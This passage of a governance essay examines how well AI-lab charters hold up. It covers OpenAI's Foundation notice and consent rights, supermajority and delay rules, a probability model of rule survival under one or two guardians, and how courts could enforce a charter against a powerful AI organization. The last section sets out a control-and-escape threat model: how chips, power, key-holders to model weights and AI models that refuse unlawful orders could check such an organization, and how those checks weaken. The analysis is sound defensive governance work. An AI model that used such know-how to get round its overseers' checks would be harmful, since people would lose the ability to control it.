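The Foundation has the right to approve changes to the PBC's mission, voting stock and governance guidelines. It also has the right to approve any change to the PBC's certificate or bylaws that particularly harms the Class N shares, even if the change is made through a merger.

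The Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits required information doesn't count. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan.

The Foundation would lose its consent rights if its board gave up the Class N shares. The events that require notice don't expressly include giving up those shares. Doing so might count as a change of control, but the Foundation's lawyers could argue that the Foundation was disposing of its own shares, not consenting to anything. The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, so the Attorney General could go to court if he found out in time.

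The rule also requires only notice to the Attorney General, not his consent. After 21 days the Foundation can go ahead unless a court stops it, and the Attorney General would probably have to prove that the directors were breaching their duty. If the rule required his consent, OpenAI would have to persuade him instead. Three weeks is very little time to investigate a complicated deal, and Delaware's review of the 2025 restructuring took more than a year.

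The safety committee has even weaker protection. The Foundation must give "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days. The Foundation must also send the Attorney General any material amendment to the committee's contract "promptly", which could mean after the amendment takes effect.

Outsiders can only partly check whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, often because there was no public sign of a breach. The Attorney General can learn more, since senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, but nothing about those meetings is public.

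Drafters could close the largest gap by requiring a court's approval before the Foundation gives up its Class N shares. For other changes, they could extend the notice period to six months and pause it while the Attorney General waits for documents.

### Rules that are too easy or too hard to change

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. If directors can change a rule at a normal meeting, they will probably do so when it threatens their lead. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is an example. But if nobody can change a rule, any mistakes in it become permanent. For example, the banker Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, left money for a school for poor white orphan boys in Philadelphia, and the school admitted its first Black pupils only in 1968, after more than a decade of lawsuits.

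People may also ignore a rule that is too rigid. Under the first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, all 13 states had to agree to an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island alone refused a 5% import duty that Congress wanted to use to pay its debts. The delegates who met in 1787 bypassed the requirement and wrote a new constitution that took effect once nine states had ratified it.

Requiring a supermajority for amendments is the simplest way to entrench a charter, but how well this protects the charter depends on who votes. At Anthropic, for example, founders and employees may hold most of the votes on changing the trust. A supermajority rule also lets a minority block a needed correction or demand something in return for its support.

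Delaying amendments protects rules from being changed in a panic. Sweden's parliament must normally pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 lasted five days, so a three-month delay would have outlasted it. But the delay would also keep a harmful rule in force for three months. If a duty to publish research turned out to help people build weapons, the organization would need a way to suspend it at once, perhaps for 30 days and with an outsider's agreement.

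Requiring an outsider's consent is usually stronger, because the outsider loses nothing when the organization gives up a profit. In 2018 the German search engine Ecosia gave a foundation a veto over any sale of the company. But an outsider can be slow or mistaken, and can change. An attorney general who had protected a charter for years might lose an election to someone who wanted to abolish it.

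Scheduled reviews make people reconsider a rule even if those in power would prefer not to. New York voters decide every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state's constitution, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. Skipping a review should have a consequence. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found that after 17 months the text still didn't reflect the company's new structure. If a review is overdue, a charter could forbid new large training runs until the organization publishes it.

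End dates are better suited to powers than to limits, because people who dislike a limit can wait for it to expire. An end date can still make sense for a limit that nobody has tried before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members used that experience in deciding to extend it indefinitely.

### How long a rule survives

If a board has a 5% chance each year of waiving a safety rule, the rule has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of lasting 20 years. Now suppose a second body must also waive the rule in the same year, and it independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The yearly chance of a waiver falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), and the rule's chance of lasting 20 years rises to about 95% (0.9975^20).

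The weak assumption is that the two bodies decide independently, because they may share members, rely on the same briefing or face the same crisis. If *q* is the chance that the second body waives the rule in a year when the first does, the probability that the rule survives *n* years is (1 − 0.05*q*)^*n*.

| Chance that the second body follows the first (*q*) | Rule survives 20 years | Rule survives 100 years |
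|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (independent) | 95% | 78% |
| 25% | 78% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 100% (same as one body) | 36% | 0.6% |

The boards of OpenAI's Foundation and PBC are probably close to the last row, since they share so many members. The Attorney General is much more independent of the company but has no vote. Both he and the boards might give way if the national government demanded a waiver during a war.

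The two waivers must also fall in the same year. If a waiver never expired, managers could obtain one and wait for the other body to weaken. Each body has a 64% chance of granting at least one waiver within 20 years. Even if the bodies decide independently, the chance that both do so is 41%, which lowers the rule's chance of surviving to 59%. A charter should therefore make unused waivers lapse after a few months.

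The 5% is only an illustration, and the real risk would not be constant. It would probably peak when the organization was closest to transformative AI and had the most to gain from breaking the rule. One year with a 50% chance of a waiver lowers the rule's chance of surviving as much as 13 or 14 years at 5%. Even a rule with two independent guardians would have only an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 years. For a rule to last that long, the risk would have to keep falling, as the lock-in argument assumes.

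### When the organization is stronger than the court

Courts rely on governments to carry out their orders. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1957, when Arkansas resisted a federal order to let Black students attend a school in Little Rock, President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers. A court that ruled against the first organization would need similar support, and a government that depended on the organization's AI for its defence might not give it. If the organization were part of the government, the government would have to enforce the order against itself.

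A company can also escape a court by moving its legal home, long before it is strong enough to defy the court's orders. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, and that June shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas. A 2025 Texas law then allowed companies to let only shareholders with at least 3% of the stock bring certain lawsuits, and Tesla adopted that limit. Drafters could require outside consent before the organization changes the state or country whose law governs it.

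They could also put assets beyond the organization's reach in advance. A company worth $1.25 trillion might place 5% of its stock, or $62.5 billion, with an independent trustee, who would give it to a charity if a court found a serious breach. To enforce the penalty, the court would need only the trustee's cooperation. The threat of losing the stock could deter a company that still needed investors, but would have little effect on an organization that could build whatever it wanted without them.

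The remaining checks on such an organization would be mostly physical. Suppliers could withhold chips or electricity, and outsiders who held part of the key to the model weights could refuse to unlock them. Employees, or AI systems trained to obey the charter, could refuse unlawful orders. These checks would weaken as the organization built its own factories and power plants, replaced its staff and retrained its models, so the people able to use them would have to act early. The charter should let them act on a court's temporary order, because a final judgment could come too late. Musk's case took almost 27 months from his first filing to the verdict and ended without a ruling on the charitable purpose.
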